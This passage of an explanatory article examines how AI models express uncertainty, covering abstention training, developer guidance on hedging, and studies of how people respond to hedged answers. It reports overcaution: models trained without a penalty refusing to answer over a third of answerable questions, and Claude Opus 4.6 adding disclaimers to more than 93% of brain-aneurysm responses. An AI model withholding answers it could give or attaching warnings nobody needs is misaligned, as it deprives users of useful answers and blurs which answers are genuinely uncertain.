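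| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The penalty is essential. Without it, the model said "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions it could have answered.

Liang and colleagues' method preserves performance on answerable questions, as they say, when compared with the untrained model. But the same kind of training without unanswerable questions produced 67.5% right answers (last row), so learning to abstain seems to have lowered the share of right answers by about ten percentage points. The drop may be smaller in larger models.

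The unanswerable questions include a maths problem that asks for x² + y without saying what y is. Liang and colleagues deliberately left out questions whose meaning is unclear, so they didn't test anything like "this surgeon" when no surgeon has been identified. The reward would be easy to adapt to that case because the missing information is obvious. But "Do surgeons work with children?" isn't missing any information, and a model trained this way might wrongly say that something is missing.

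### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance that favours stating real uncertainty and discourages needless hedging. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said that a model should generally express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. The first version, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, "Some do" is better than "I'm not sure, but some might" if the model has good evidence that some do.

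In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey no more and no less confidence than it has. Anthropic also considers deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people a failure of honesty.

In November 2025, Anthropic published the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. If a user demanded a simple yes or no on a complex or contested issue, the prompt allowed Claude to decline, give a fuller answer and explain why a short one wouldn't be appropriate. The passage was mainly about political balance, so it is unclear whether it would cover a question about surgeons, but the permission is hardly needed there because "Some do" is nearly as short as "yes".

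Developers revise these documents often, and a model doesn't necessarily behave as they describe. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* measured how models answered questions about unruptured brain aneurysms, weak spots in an artery that may burst. Claude Opus 4.6 added disclaimers to more than 93% of its responses, whether the person was anxious about treatment or about a rupture. GPT-5.4 almost never added any, and it used fewer hedging words when the worry was about a rupture, 1.03 per 100 words compared with 1.35.

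Disclaimers may well be appropriate in nearly every conversation about a brain aneurysm, but if they appear almost every time, readers can't use them to work out which answers are less certain.

### How do people react to a hedged answer?

When a system expresses uncertainty, people can trust it less and still benefit. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

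Doctors can also trust AI too much. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes earlier studies in which intensive-care doctors deferred to AI systems they considered reliable, even when this went against their own intuition. In Managed Healthcare Executive, Lange suggests one reason is that disagreeing with a fluent, reasonable-sounding recommendation takes effort on a busy shift. No one has yet tested whether more clarifying questions from BODHI would help those doctors or just slow them down.

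Lowering people's trust in an answer is useful when it is likely to be wrong. But if a model has reliable figures about surgeons, saying "I'm not sure, but some surgeons work with children" could make people doubt a correct answer for no reason.
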